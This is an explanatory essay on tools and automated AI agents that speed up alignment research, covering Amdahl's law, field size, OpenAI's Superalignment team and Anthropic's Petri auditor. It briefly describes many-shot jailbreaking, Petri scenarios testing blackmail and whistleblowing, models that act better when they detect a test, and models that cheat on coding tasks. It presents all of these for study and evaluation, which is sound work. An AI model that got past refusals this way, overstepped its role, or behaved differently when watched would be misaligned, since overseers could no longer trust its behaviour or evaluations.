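# Tools for speeding up AI alignment research

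## What alignment research is and why its speed matters

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems reliably pursue the aims their developers and users intend. Most of it now concerns large language models. These programs learn to produce text from enormous collections of writing, and companies then train them further to act as assistants. This further training works imperfectly, and assistants still flatter people, make up facts, or earn a high score on a task through a shortcut that nobody wanted. Alignment researchers try to find out why, and how to detect and prevent such behaviour. Many of them worry less about today's assistants than about later systems that could outthink the people supervising them. The field is part of AI safety, which also covers security, misuse and policy.

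### An experiment and a definition

Suppose a model correctly answers that the Great Wall of China is not visible from the Moon when asked a neutral question, but agrees when a user says that it is visible and asks for confirmation. Researchers call this sycophancy. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) defines it as caving to a user's stated belief instead of holding to the truth.

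To train the habit away, a researcher collects questions with known answers, adds a mistaken opinion to each, and counts how often the model agrees with the opinion. The questions and scoring rule form a benchmark. The researcher then trains the model, for example on conversations in which an assistant politely maintains its answer, and counts again. Chen and colleagues express the gain as a share of the possible improvement: (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score). A model that goes from 60% to 80% has made half the possible improvement.

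A better score can mislead because the model may have picked up the quirks of the test. Careful researchers therefore also keep a held-out benchmark, a test hidden from whoever tunes the method, to see whether the method works beyond the tests used in tuning. The training may also have made the model worse at other tasks, so Chen and colleagues reject any method that clearly lowers the model's scores in general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions.

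All of this is empirical alignment research, which people settle mainly by experiments on models. Conceptual alignment research relies mainly on argument, definitions and theory. For example, Chen and colleagues count a model as deceptive when, under pressure, it states something it privately knows to be false. That is a sensible basis for a benchmark, because researchers can ask a question neutrally, ask it again with a reason to lie, and compare the answers. But it is unclear what it means for a model to know something. A model may answer two phrasings of the same question differently even without pressure, in which case it has no settled belief to contradict. A model playing a villain in a story says false things without deceiving anyone. Another could mislead a user with only true statements, which the definition doesn't count as deception. Somebody worried about future systems would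 also want to know whether deception requires an intention, or whether it is enough that false statements were rewarded in training. Running the benchmark again can't answer these questions, but the answers matter to experimenters because a lie detector built on the wrong definition will pass models it should flag.

The difference between empirical and conceptual work also affects how much machines can help. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), argues that much empirical work looks like normal science, which people have a good record of judging, whereas for conceptual work they have little to go on except thinking hard about it. Even empirical work is harder to judge than the sycophancy example suggests. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that nobody can directly measure whether a very advanced AI is aligned.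 Researchers instead measure proxies, such as performance on honesty tests, and must judge how informative those proxies are. Some problems are hard-to-supervise tasks, meaning that they have no clear test of success and that people make systematic errors when judging them. Two standard examples are overseeing a system more capable than its overseers and getting a model to reveal what it knows.

### The stages of a project

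An alignment project passes through six stages, shown here for sycophancy.

1. **Choose a problem.** Is flattery worth months of work, and would a fix for today's models carry over to later ones?
2. **Make it precise.** Decide what counts as caving, as against sensibly deferring to a user who knows better.
3. **Design an experiment.** Pick the model, the training method, the comparison, and the result that would count against the idea.
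4. **Build and run it.** Write the code, prepare the data, train the model, fix what breaks.
5. **Interpret it.** Work out whether the model became more truthful or merely more argumentative.
6. **Persuade others.** Write the work up so that sceptical colleagues can check it and a developer might use it.

Conceptual projects follow the same outline, except that the "experiment" may be a proof or a search for counterexamples like the villain and the true but misleading sentences above. Few projects go through the stages in order. Researchers often return to the second stage after a puzzling result at the fifth.

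Software can make a single stage of research much faster. A task speed-up is how many times faster people finish one kind of task, while a research speed-up is how many times faster the research as a whole reaches results of the same worth. The research speed-up can be far smaller, usually because a rate-limiting step takes so much of the total time that speeding up the other steps changes little.

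Choosing the problem, making it precise and interpreting the result all depend heavily on judgement. Researchers use the term "research taste" for judgement about which problems, experiments and explanations are worth pursuing. Much of it is tacit skill, which an expert does well but has not put into words, and may be unable to without help. A skill becomes legible once somebody has described it well enough for another person or a machine to learn, check or copy it.

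### Fast-moving systems, few researchers

Alignment research is urgent mainly because AI is advancing quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities useful for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. Developers also use those abilities to build the next models. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

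The figure of two is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company has said that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, interprets the METR assessment as a sign that Anthropic has already met it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

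The argument for faster alignment research is that if AI does more and more of the work of making systems capable, while safety work still depends on a small number of people, those people may run out of time. Carlsmith calls this a recipe for disaster unless the safety work turns out to be small or developers hold back. Carlsmith favours holding back but doubts that the world will manage a long pause. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) gives the same reason for its experiments, that safety research has to keep pace.

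Few people work on alignment. The newest headcount available, Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), estimates about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety and 500 in non-technical work such as policy and advocacy, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. The technical figure comes closest to alignment research, although it includes neighbouring fields such as AI security. It has grown by about 21% a year and would reach roughly 730 by the autumn of 2026 at that rate. One reader replied that the AI capabilities field seemed to be growing by 30 to 40% a year.

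These numbers are rough. McAleese looked at the team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work of 70 technical organisations, then intuitively guessed the size of each. A reader noticed that McAleese's figures for past years had all risen since the 2022 version, and inferred that the true present count might be 50 to 100% higher, or 900 to 1,200 technical people. McAleese accepted the observation but attributed part of the rise to a change of method, because the new version assumes that each organisation has always had its current number of staff.

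Experienced researchers are scarcer. In 2023 the alignment researcher John Wentworth estimated that the number of people who had spent more than a couple of years on the hard central problems was in the low dozens at most. His estimate is dated and covers a much narrower group than McAleese's count, so the two do not show growth from dozens to hundreds. Theory still seems to be a small part of the field. In McAleese's table, the active organisations listed under agent foundations (the mathematical theory of goal-directed systems) or theoretical safety research add up to 12 full-time equivalents, though some conceptual researchers surely work in organisations listed under other headings. Still, fellowships bring in newcomers much faster than the field produces senior people to supervise them.

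### From tools to automated researchers

Software can help this small group of people do more in two broad ways. A research tool speeds up part of the work while a person still does the main thinking, such as a search engine for papers or a coding assistant. An automated alignment researcher (AAR) is an AI agent that proposes, runs and interprets alignment experiments without step-by-step human direction. *AI-Assisted Alignment*, a topic page on LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate takes place, covers both, from weak tools to advanced systems that do original research.

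Many arrangements fall in between. An agent might build and run an experiment that a person designed, or suggest the next experiment and let the person choose. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) reports that the best current results come from this kind of shared work. Agents can now attempt an AI research project from beginning to end, but they do better working with people, who contribute most by coming up with ideas. The evidence for this comes from creating benchmarks, which is a fairly specific kind of research.

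The extreme case is what Carlsmith calls hand-off, in which humans no longer play a meaningful part in ensuring that the research is safe or good. Using an AAR does not require hand-off. People can let it work, read what it produces, and step in only when they find a problem.

### From Leike's proposal to the first AARs

In April 2022, Jan Leike, then on the alignment team at the AI company OpenAI, published *A minimal viable product for alignment*. The title borrows a start-up term for the simplest usable version of a product. Leike applied it to an AI system aligned well enough to speed up the research needed to align more capable systems.

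The reasoning went roughly as follows. A complete solution to alignment may be beyond what humans can find unaided, but building an AI research helper may not be. The helper need not be smarter than the best human experts, because machines work faster and can try many things in parallel. People also find it easier to recognise a promising idea than to have one, so a model could generate a hundred ideas, or a million, and people could keep the best. Leike's team had more good projects than people to pursue them, and automation would let an organisation make more progress by spending money on computing power. A research helper would also be easier to align than a system deployed in the world, because it needs no access to the open internet and need not reveal everything it knows.

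The argument depends mostly on its claim about recognising good ideas. Leike granted that the plan fails if people cannot judge an alignment proposal even with AI assistance, and answered that proposals written by humans would then fail too. This answer is only partly convincing because, as Carlsmith observes, people usually have some evidence that a human colleague is honestly trying to do good work. They may lack that evidence about an AI, and would then have to judge the output itself more strictly. Leike also conceded that a similar system might speed up general AI progress more than alignment research, since the daily work of the two is so similar, but he expected that automation to arrive anyway. According to one response on the Alignment Forum, getting good alignment research out of early AI is about as important as doing the research directly, but delegation could go wrong in many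 ways.

Others looked at what researchers could use straight away. A survey of alignment researchers' tools and workflows opened in March 2022, and its organisers published the results that December. *Cyborgism*, published in February 2023, proposed that people think in close partnership with language models. In an essay on weak AI tools that same year, Wentworth argued that tool builders need first-hand experience of the hard problems, because the most valuable tools would depend on skills that strong researchers rarely make explicit.

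OpenAI adopted the more ambitious idea in July 2023. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, that aimed to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and run it on vast amounts of computing power. The automated researcher would then "solve the rest of the problem", aligning AI far more capable than people, according to AXRP's interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). To make that first researcher trustworthy, the team planned to use AI systems to help humans evaluate work too difficult for them alone, and to study how models extend what they learn to tasks that nobody can supervise. It would also search automatically for bad behaviour and for warning signs inside the model, then test the whole process by deliberately training misaligned models and checking that its methods caught them.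 OpenAI set a four-year deadline and promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

The team lasted less than a year. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024, after Sutskever and Leike had resigned, and reassigned its remaining staff of about 25. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything near the promised share. According to one of them, nobody had settled whether the promise meant 20% a year for four years or 5% a year. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. The episode is therefore poor evidence on whether the plan could have worked, but it does suggest that a company may not provide the computing power it promises.

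Anthropic introduced working automated alignment researchers (AARs) in 2026. In its April study, *Automated Alignment Researchers*, nine copies of a Claude model looked for ways to let a weak model supervise the training of a stronger one, a problem that the Superalignment team had also studied. Anthropic deliberately picked a problem with a single objective score, and acknowledged that most alignment problems are much less neat. In August, Chen and colleagues used AARs to work on ten measurable failures, including sycophancy and deception.

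Whether such methods reach the rest of the field depends on three questions. Can tools or AARs make alignment research as a whole several times faster, rather than only individual tasks? Which of the best researchers' tacit skills would someone have to make explicit first? And can tools replace those researchers, or only help the same few people do more work?

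## How faster tasks translate into faster research

The usual way to calculate a research speed-up from a task speed-up is Amdahl's law, a formula from computer design. Amdahl (1967) argued against building computers from many processors working in parallel. About 40% of the instructions that computers carried out were for "housekeeping", or managing data, which seemed to have to happen in sequence. Effort spent on parallel processing would therefore be wasted unless sequential processing sped up by almost as much. Engineers later turned this argument into the formula.

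### Amdahl's law

Applied to research, the formula is:

research speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the total time that a task took before the tool arrived, and s is the task speed-up. If the whole project used to take one unit of time, it now takes 1 − p for the other work plus p/s for the faster task. The research speed-up is the old duration divided by the new one, or 1/(1 − p + p/s). However large s becomes, the research speed-up can't exceed 1/(1 − p).

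Suppose coding takes up 30% of a project's time and a tool reduces that time to zero. The other 70% remains, so research goes 1/0.7 ≈ 1.43 times as fast.

The gain is smaller where deciding what to do takes most of the time. In the 2023 essay on weak AI tools, Wentworth wrote that coding an experiment took hours to days, while figuring out which experiment would be useful took weeks to months. If coding takes 2 days and deciding takes 30, making the coding instant would cut the project from 32 days to 30, a 1.07x speed-up.

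The formula also gives the share of work, p, that tools must cover to reach a given speedup. For research to go five times faster, it must take a fifth of the time. If tools make the tasks they cover ten times faster, then 1 − 0.9p = 0.2, so they must cover about 89% of the work. Doubling the speed of research would require covering only about 56%. Few projects spend 89% of their time building and running experiments, so a fivefold gain requires tools that also help with choosing problems, making them precise and interpreting results.

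When tasks speed up by different amounts, the fraction of the original time a project still takes is the sum of each task's share of that time divided by its speed-up. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) uses optimistic upper limits of about 100 times for cognitive tasks and 25 times for physical ones. At those limits, a project whose time was split evenly between the two would go 40 times faster, and physical tasks would take 80% of the remaining time.

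In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, Africa (2026) predicted in March that AI would almost fully automate the execution of well-specified alignment experiments within 6 to 12 months. Africa thinks the main bottleneck is strategic judgement and turning vague concerns into precise questions. For the latter, Africa expects about a twofold gain from using AI as a sparring partner, but admits that the quantitative evidence is thin. On the generous assumption that execution took no time and everything else went twice as fast, a project that was half execution would go four times faster, but the 32-day project above would go only 2.1 times faster. A fivefold gain would require execution to have taken up at least 60% of the original time.

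### How much a tool can add while a person does the thinking

Wentworth expected the benefit of tools to be limited as long as people still do most of the important thinking. Google search helps researchers, but it did not make research a hundred times more productive. Wentworth thought tools of this kind could plausibly double research productivity or, optimistically, perhaps increase it five to ten times.

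These figures refer to the rate-limiting steps of research on hard alignment problems. Wentworth thought that people could more easily get a five- or tenfold gain in general writing or coding, but that this would help little with the hard problems. In the 32-day project, a tool that doubled the speed of deciding would cut that step from 30 days to 15. With the 2 days of coding, the project would take 17 days, 1.9 times faster than before. If deciding went ten times faster, the project would take 5 days, 6.4 times faster than before. Coding would then be 40% of the work, so a better coding tool would become worth having.

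The numbers are one researcher's guess from before AI agents could run experiments on their own. The reason for the ceiling still applies whenever a person has to do the main thinking, but not when an AAR does it.

One commenter on the essay could not think of any product that had tripled the speed of research. The commenter thought mathematical software and Google Scholar had made research perhaps 1.3 to 2 times more productive. Another commenter, who was building tools for alignment researchers, was aiming for at least a tenfold improvement.

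The first commenter also suggested that anyone who believes a tool has tripled their output ask themselves whether they would rather work nine hours a day without it or three hours with it, and which would get more done. Someone who says a coding assistant makes them three times faster may be thinking only of the hours they spend coding, whereas the nine-hour day also includes six more hours for thinking.

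### Cheap tasks get done more often

Amdahl's law assumes that the amount of work stays fixed, but people do more of a task when it takes less time. Gustafson (1988) raised this objection in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* after running three physics simulations on 1,024 processors at Sandia National Laboratories. Between 0.4% and 0.8% of the work had to be done in sequence, so Amdahl's law would have limited the speed-up to between about 110 and 200. Gustafson reported speed-ups of more than 1,000 because the simulations had been enlarged to use the extra processors, and the comparison was with the time one processor would have needed for the larger simulation.

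A researcher's overall speedup also depends on whether it is measured on the work they do with AI or the work they did before. In a note on coding transcripts, METR (2026) gives the example of someone who spends four hours coding with an AI agent, at four times their old speed, and four hours in meetings. Without AI, that day's work would have taken 16 + 4 = 20 hours, so the person seems to be 2.5 times faster. But if they also spent half of their old eight-hour day coding, that day's work now takes 1 + 4 = 5 hours, so Amdahl's law gives a speedup of only 1.6 times.

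METR (2026), in a later note on how people switch between tasks, says the true gain in value should lie between these figures. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) sets out the underlying model, in which a person divides a fixed amount of time among tasks to get the most value. One of METR's illustrations measures value by multiplying the amounts of the two tasks and taking the square root, which gives a doubling for the day of coding and meetings. The range widens as tools improve. If coding went 20 times faster, the gain would be 1.9 times using the old mix of work, 10.5 times using the new mix, and 4.5 times using the value formula. All this holds only if people know how much the tool helps with each task and spend their time accordingly.

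A "Cadillac task" is METR's term for a task that people do only because AI has made it quick. For example, a researcher might spend an hour building an interactive dashboard that would once have taken days, although the project hardly needs it. METR (2026) therefore asked technical workers about speed and value separately, and the workers reported a larger gain in speed than in value.

Amdahl's law can also underestimate the speedup, because plentiful code can partly replace other work. A researcher might try five methods instead of thinking hard about which one to try. Anthropic had reported that its researchers were producing eight times as much code, and Kwa (2026), who works at METR, modelled how much this would speed up their research. If coding used to take half their time and became eight times faster, Amdahl's law gives an overall speedup of 1.8 times. Kwa's simplest model, which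 lets code replace some other work, gives the square root of 8, or about 2.8 times.

Kwa also considered what would happen if every result needed code and other work in a fixed ratio. If coding went from taking half of researchers' time to taking none, they could do twice as much of the other work and use at most twice as much code. An eightfold rise in code contradicts this, unless much of the new code is less valuable than the old. Kwa thinks some of it may be, because AI might write longer programs for the same function, and people might write code they barely need or write it for fun. The calculation concerns AI research in general. In conceptual alignment research, code can probably replace less of the other work, because writing more code can't settle questions such as whether deception requires an intention.

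### Parallel work and waiting for computers

Ten agents running ten experiments at once produce more results per week, but no single experiment finishes sooner. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* therefore distinguishes serial from parallel labour acceleration. A serial acceleration of four means that AI help is worth as much as having every employee work four times faster. A parallel acceleration of four means that it is worth as much as having four times as many employees, which is much less useful. Five one-week experiments that each depend on the previous result take five weeks, however many agents are available.

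The critical path is the longest chain of tasks that must be done one after another. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), an analysis of AI in chip design, warns that elapsed time depends on this path, on competition for shared resources and on when people are available. Adding up the time each tool saves can therefore misstate the total time saved. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies Amdahl's law, treating the new part of a task, which needs human thought, as the fraction that can't be done in parallel (1 − p). More agents then help only with the routine part. The paper assumes this rather than measuring it, and the limit would weaken if AI became good at the new part.

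Experiments also need computing power. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) asked five researchers at leading AI companies about an extreme case, in which 30 digital copies replaced each employee and each copy thought 30 times faster. The interviews suggested that even with 900 times as much thinking, a shortage of computing power for experiments would probably hold progress back.

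Redwood Research roughly estimates that the speed of AI research rises with serial labour acceleration to the power 0.55 times computing power to the power 0.45. If everyone worked four times faster with the same computing power, research would speed up by about 2.15 times. Redwood Research is unsure of the exponents, and the other values it considers somewhat plausible give a speedup of between 1.5 and 2.6 times.

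Economists have not settled how far thinking can replace computing power. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reaches opposite conclusions with two economic models. In the baseline model, thinking and computing power easily replace each other. In the other, which accounts for the growing size of experiments on the most advanced AI models, extra thinking achieves little without extra computers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) identifies human labour and data as other possible bottlenecks, so buying more computers may leave research limited by one of those instead.

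These sources all discuss research that makes AI more capable. Alignment experiments on large models face similar delays, while work on a definition or a proof needs far less computing power. Better judgement can also reduce these delays. In the online discussion *Couldn't the Amdahl's Law argument work in the opposite direction*, one participant argues that if 1% of the work gets little help from AI, research can go at most about 100 times faster, but grants that choosing experiments very well could partly make up for slow execution. For example, a researcher who can pick the one experiment in ten that settles a question doesn't have to run the other nine.

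### Changes in quality

Amdahl's law predicts the research speed-up accurately only if the faster work is as good as the slower work it replaces. If coding takes 30 days of a 100-day project, a tool that makes coding ten times faster cuts the project to 73 days, a speed-up of 1.37. But if the tool introduces errors that force researchers to redo one project in five from the start, the average rises to about 88 days and the speed-up falls to 1.14. A tool that catches mistakes could speed up research without making any single task faster.

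Faster production can also overload the people who judge quality. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that human code review became a bottleneck as the amount of code grew, and that employees came up with far more ideas and tools than the company could pursue. In both cases, a step that used to take little of the total time began to limit the overall pace once earlier steps sped up.

### Four quantities that people confuse

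Claims that AI makes researchers "three times more productive" can refer to at least four quantities, which can differ widely. In an invented example, a researcher works 40 hours a week and spends 10 of them coding one experiment. A new tool cuts the coding to one hour, so the researcher runs three experiments a week and works 44 hours to keep up with the results. The two extra experiments are less important than the first, and colleagues judge the week's work to be worth 1.32 times as much as before. Several other groups are running similar experiments, so the field moves only 1.1 times as fast.

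| Quantity | What it compares | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved on a task | Time for the same task without and with the tool | 10 times faster |
| Value of output | Worth of everything a person or team produces in a given period | 1.32 times higher |
| Output per human hour | Value of output divided by the hours people work | 1.2 times higher |
| Rate of progress of a field | How quickly the whole field reaches results of the same worth | 1.1 times higher |

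Time saved is easier to measure than the value of the work or the field's rate of progress, because it only requires timing the task. Measuring value requires someone to judge what the work was worth, which is hard in alignment because the importance of a result may stay unclear for years. The field's rate of progress depends on more than individual productivity. It can rise because organisations hire more people, even if nobody gets more done per hour. One group's work can also speed up everyone else's, for example if it finds a clear definition of deception that saves other researchers months of work on bad benchmarks.

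## Tools for reading, coding, experimenting and brainstorming

How much a tool can speed up alignment research depends on how researchers spend their time, but there is little evidence on that, and it is old. The 22 respondents to the 2022 survey spent most of their time reading, talking with colleagues, writing and brainstorming, but the mix varied a lot. One person spent 50% of their time programming experiments, 20% reading and 15% developing ideas, and thought developing ideas probably had the most impact. By Amdahl's law, a tool that made programming instant would at most double this person's speed. Another spent 60% of their time thinking alone, and would work only about 1.7 times as fast even if everything else took no time.

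The organisers also asked which tools people would want if the tools worked, an optimistic assumption given GPT-3, the OpenAI model then in use. Many respondents strongly agreed that an AI version of their favourite alignment researcher that could comment on drafts would help them. They also wanted summaries, because there was too much to read, and were less interested in a copy of the Alignment Forum with posts and comments written by GPT. The request for an AI researcher fits one respondent's report that discussing ideas took less than 2% of their time but was the most valuable part of it. But a convincing copy of a strong researcher would need habits of thought that few researchers have written down.

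### Reading

A researcher looking for work on training models to keep to a correct answer under social pressure will miss a paper that calls this "robustness to user beliefs" if the search engine only matches words. Newer tools convert the question and every stored passage into lists of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings, and return the closest matches. A question-answering tool then gives those passages to a language model, which writes an answer with references. *Tips and Code for Empirical Research Workflows* (Hughes and Perez, early 2025) recommended one tool of each kind to people doing alignment experiments. Matching by meaning is especially useful in a young field without settled terms. One survey respondent wanted help finding out whether someone had already had the same idea "but with different names for everything".

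These tools fail in ways that are easy to miss. If the search doesn't find the relevant paper, the model may still write a fluent answer from the papers it did find, or cite a real paper for a claim it doesn't support. *Opportunities and challenges of generative AI in the research lifecycle* (Sadeghi, Nakamura and colleagues, 2026) warns about plausible fabrications and points out that researchers new to a field may not know which questions to ask. A newcomer who asks for the best lie detectors could get an accurate list and never learn that people disagree about what counts as a lie.

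The survey's organisers also released a dataset of alignment writing. About half of the respondents published mainly on the Alignment Forum, so a collection of journal articles would miss much of the field. The organisers planned to train GPT models further on these texts, so that the models could summarise alignment research or expand an outline into a draft post. They intended to keep most of their tools private, however, because researchers working on AI capabilities could use them too. One reader guessed that a model trained on a newsletter of alignment summaries would do badly even at summarising blog posts. Current models can summarise a post without special training, so such a dataset is now more useful for search than for training.

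One respondent doubted that tools for digesting large literatures would speed up alignment research much, because they thought the field depends more on understanding half-formed ideas from a few people who know what they are doing. If so, a reading tool can help only once those people have written their ideas down.

Reading is still one of the main things scientists use AI for. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million scientific messages to ChatGPT from 1,819 academic scientists, in fields from biology to mathematics. All three work at or for OpenAI. Reading made up 27.7% of the average scientist's messages and writing 26.9%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026). Requests for AI to do a whole piece of research on its own made up 0.4%. After about a third of requests, scientists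 asked for clarification, checking or a revision. 智东西's *科学家拿AI干什么？* (2026) reports that in a separate survey of 251 participants, the most commonly named difficulty was the time needed to check and correct output, which 45.4% named.

The scientists had applied for free access to ChatGPT, so they were probably keener on AI than most. OpenAI also used software to sort the messages, and nobody read them to check the sorting. More importantly, the number of messages is a poor measure of how much AI helped. A researcher might send thirty messages about the wording of an abstract and one that exposes a flaw in an experiment. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) covers 207,000 research sessions with Claude. Its main result, as summarised in Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), is that scientists use AI mainly for work it can already do well, and less for the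 problems they find hardest.

### Coding and running experiments

John Hughes, an independent alignment researcher, and his collaborator Ethan Perez of Anthropic wrote a guide that describes how a productive group ran experiments just before coding agents became good. It distinguishes two ways of working. In "de-risk mode", a researcher tries to find out as quickly as possible whether an idea has promise, usually in a notebook, a document that mixes code with its results. Perez spends about 75% of his time this way. He first tested many-shot jailbreaking in about 50 lines of code. This technique gets past a model's refusals by filling the prompt with examples of an assistant complying. In "extended project mode", researchers turn promising notebooks into properly tested code and review each other's changes, because a single bug can force them to rerun days or weeks of experiments.

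Much of the work of running experiments is the same in every project. Researchers send thousands of prompts to a model, save the answers, train a model on new data and draw charts. Hughes and Perez therefore released two collections of code, one with tools for running and training models and the other with example projects that newcomers can copy. They also recommend keeping a dated folder for each experiment, so that anyone can repeat it, and saving every model response, so that a crash does not waste money.

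The AI tools in the guide already look dated. Hughes and Perez considered coding assistants essential, but they mostly meant editors where a person highlights code and asks a model to rewrite it. They also tried Devin, an early agent that cost $500 a month, but it got stuck on the wrong version of Python. They still thought automated research would probably work like Devin in future. One reader was already describing experiments vaguely out loud to a combination of AI tools, which then ran them.

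An agent can now do most of the steps between an idea and a chart. Suppose a researcher wonders whether a model caves more often to users who claim to be experts. The work might go like this:

1. The researcher writes a paragraph describing the question, names the model, and gives the agent access to the group's shared code.
2. The agent reads the code, finds the functions for sending prompts, and proposes a plan. The researcher adds a condition in which the user is an expert in an unrelated subject.
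3. The agent takes 200 questions with known answers and writes four versions of each: a neutral one, one with a mistaken opinion, and one for each kind of expert.
4. It tries ten questions, reads the error messages and fixes its code.
5. It runs all 800 prompts and saves the answers.
6. It marks each answer as caving or not, draws a bar chart with error bars, and writes a summary.

The researcher may only write the first paragraph, correct the plan and look at the chart. This is risky because a chart from faulty code can look just like one from correct code. In a comment on the guide, an experienced researcher listed mistakes of this kind. One is taking the first items of an unshuffled dataset. If the first 200 questions are all about capital cities, the chart only shows how the model behaves on capital cities. Another is sending prompts in a different format from the one the developer used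 in training, which can make a good model look bad. The scoring may also be wrong. A careless scorer will count a polite correction, such as "You're right that many people believe this, but it's false", as caving.

The commenter recommends looking at the raw data, predicting roughly what the results should look like, and investigating anything surprising. An agent can do some of this if asked. Hughes and Perez also list questions to answer before starting an experiment, such as which result the researcher expects and whether learning it would be useful. Those questions matter more when experiments take little effort, because an agent will run a pointless experiment as readily as a good one. Some agents now also choose the experiments and run whole projects.

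### Petri and other instruments for studying models

General coding tools help with any AI research, but researchers built some tools specifically to find bad behaviour in AI models. Petri, short for Parallel Exploration Tool for Risky Interactions, uses one AI model to test another in invented situations. Anthropic released Petri in October 2025 and reports using it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. The company later handed development to the nonprofit Meridian Labs so that people would see Petri's results as neutral.

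To test by hand whether a model would blackmail someone, a researcher has to invent a scenario, write a fictional company's emails, build the software the model will use, run the model, read the transcripts and add up the results. With Petri, the researcher still chooses the hypothesis and the scenario, but the software automates most of the other steps. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes three roles, which different models can fill: an auditor that runs the test, a target that takes it and a judge that scores it.

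1. The researcher writes a "seed", a short description of what to test. Petri comes with more than 170. One concerns sycophancy towards a user in a manic episode.
2. The auditor turns the seed into a scenario. It invents the user and writes the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. If the scenario needs an email account or a database, the auditor makes one up and writes whatever it returns.
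3. The auditor talks to the target for up to 30 turns by default. If the target resists, the auditor can go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else.
4. The judge reads the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on up to 38 dimensions, such as unprompted sycophancy, with a written reason that cites particular messages.
5. The researcher reads the most worrying transcripts, and rewrites the seed if the auditor misunderstood it.

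Petri runs many seeds at once, and the full set typically takes a few hours.

Researchers can also change one detail at a time to find out what causes a behaviour. Anthropic used Petri to do this for whistleblowing. It placed models in fictional organisations, gave them routine tasks such as summarising documents, and hid evidence of wrongdoing in the files. Some models tried to report the wrongdoing to outsiders, but they did so less when the system prompt gave them less freedom to act or when the organisation's leaders were not involved. Some also tried to report harmless acts, such as dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in candy, which suggests that they were partly following a familiar story instead of weighing the harm. A researcher building each variation by hand might never have tested the harmless acts.

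Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) treats Petri's scores as useful mainly for comparing models. The scores do not measure how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use, because the seeds are designed to elicit misbehavior and the auditor can retry when an approach fails. For the 2.0 release, Anthropic ran each target model through 181 seeds with each of two auditors, and had three judges score all 362 transcripts.

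A more serious problem is that models often detect that they are being tested and may behave better as a result. To reduce this, Anthropic had a second model check each of the auditor's messages and send back implausible ones for rewriting, and had staff rewrite the seeds with more concrete detail. On Claude models, the two remedies together cut the rate at which targets showed test awareness by a median of 47.3%. Anthropic tuned the remedies against cases where the model stated that it was being tested, and had no firm evidence of their effect on unspoken suspicion. The more realistic scenarios also hid the temptations better, so some models scored well only because they never noticed them.

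Giving the auditor real material also makes audits more realistic. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, supplied real system prompts, tool definitions and code for tests of whether models cheat on programming tasks. The audits' "realism win rate", a measure of how hard they are to tell from real use, rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The rate of cheating did not change significantly, which is mildly reassuring about the older, less realistic tests of cheating but provides little evidence about other behaviours.

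Petri saves researchers much of the work of turning an idea into a transcript, but they still have to think of what might go wrong. Anthropic's team reports spending most of its seed-writing time listing possible behaviours and scenarios, including ones that may matter only for more capable models.

Other tools label a model's features, which are patterns of internal activity that seem to correspond to concepts. A large model has far too many features for people to label by hand, so the software collects passages that strongly activate a feature and asks a language model what they have in common. It then tests the proposed label by asking a model to use it to predict which other passages will activate the feature. This produces a searchable list of labels, scored by how well they predict activation. When OpenAI labelled the units of GPT-2, an older model, this way in 2023, most labels scored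 poorly. A label can also fit the strongest examples and miss the weaker ones. A feature labelled "lying" might respond to any fiction about liars, so a researcher who used it to detect lies would get false positives.

### Brainstorming

In 2023 Nicholas Kees and the pseudonymous researcher janus proposed cyborgism, in which people use language models to extend their own thinking instead of as assistants. It relies on base models, which have been trained to continue text but not to act as assistants. These models have no steady aim, so the person supplies the direction. The historical simulations that janus wrote with GPT-3, for example, soon drifted into surrealism and psychological horror.

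The main example is Loom, a writing program that janus built. A researcher might begin with a few paragraphs on whether deception requires an intention, and a language model writes several continuations. The researcher keeps and edits the most interesting one, then asks for more or returns to an earlier point to start another branch. The text grows into a tree of alternatives. janus could steer the text almost anywhere by choosing between branches, without writing anything. The researcher ends up with passages worth developing and a better sense of how the model behaves. The tool fails when the researcher follows eloquent nonsense or spends hours on branches that produce nothing useful.

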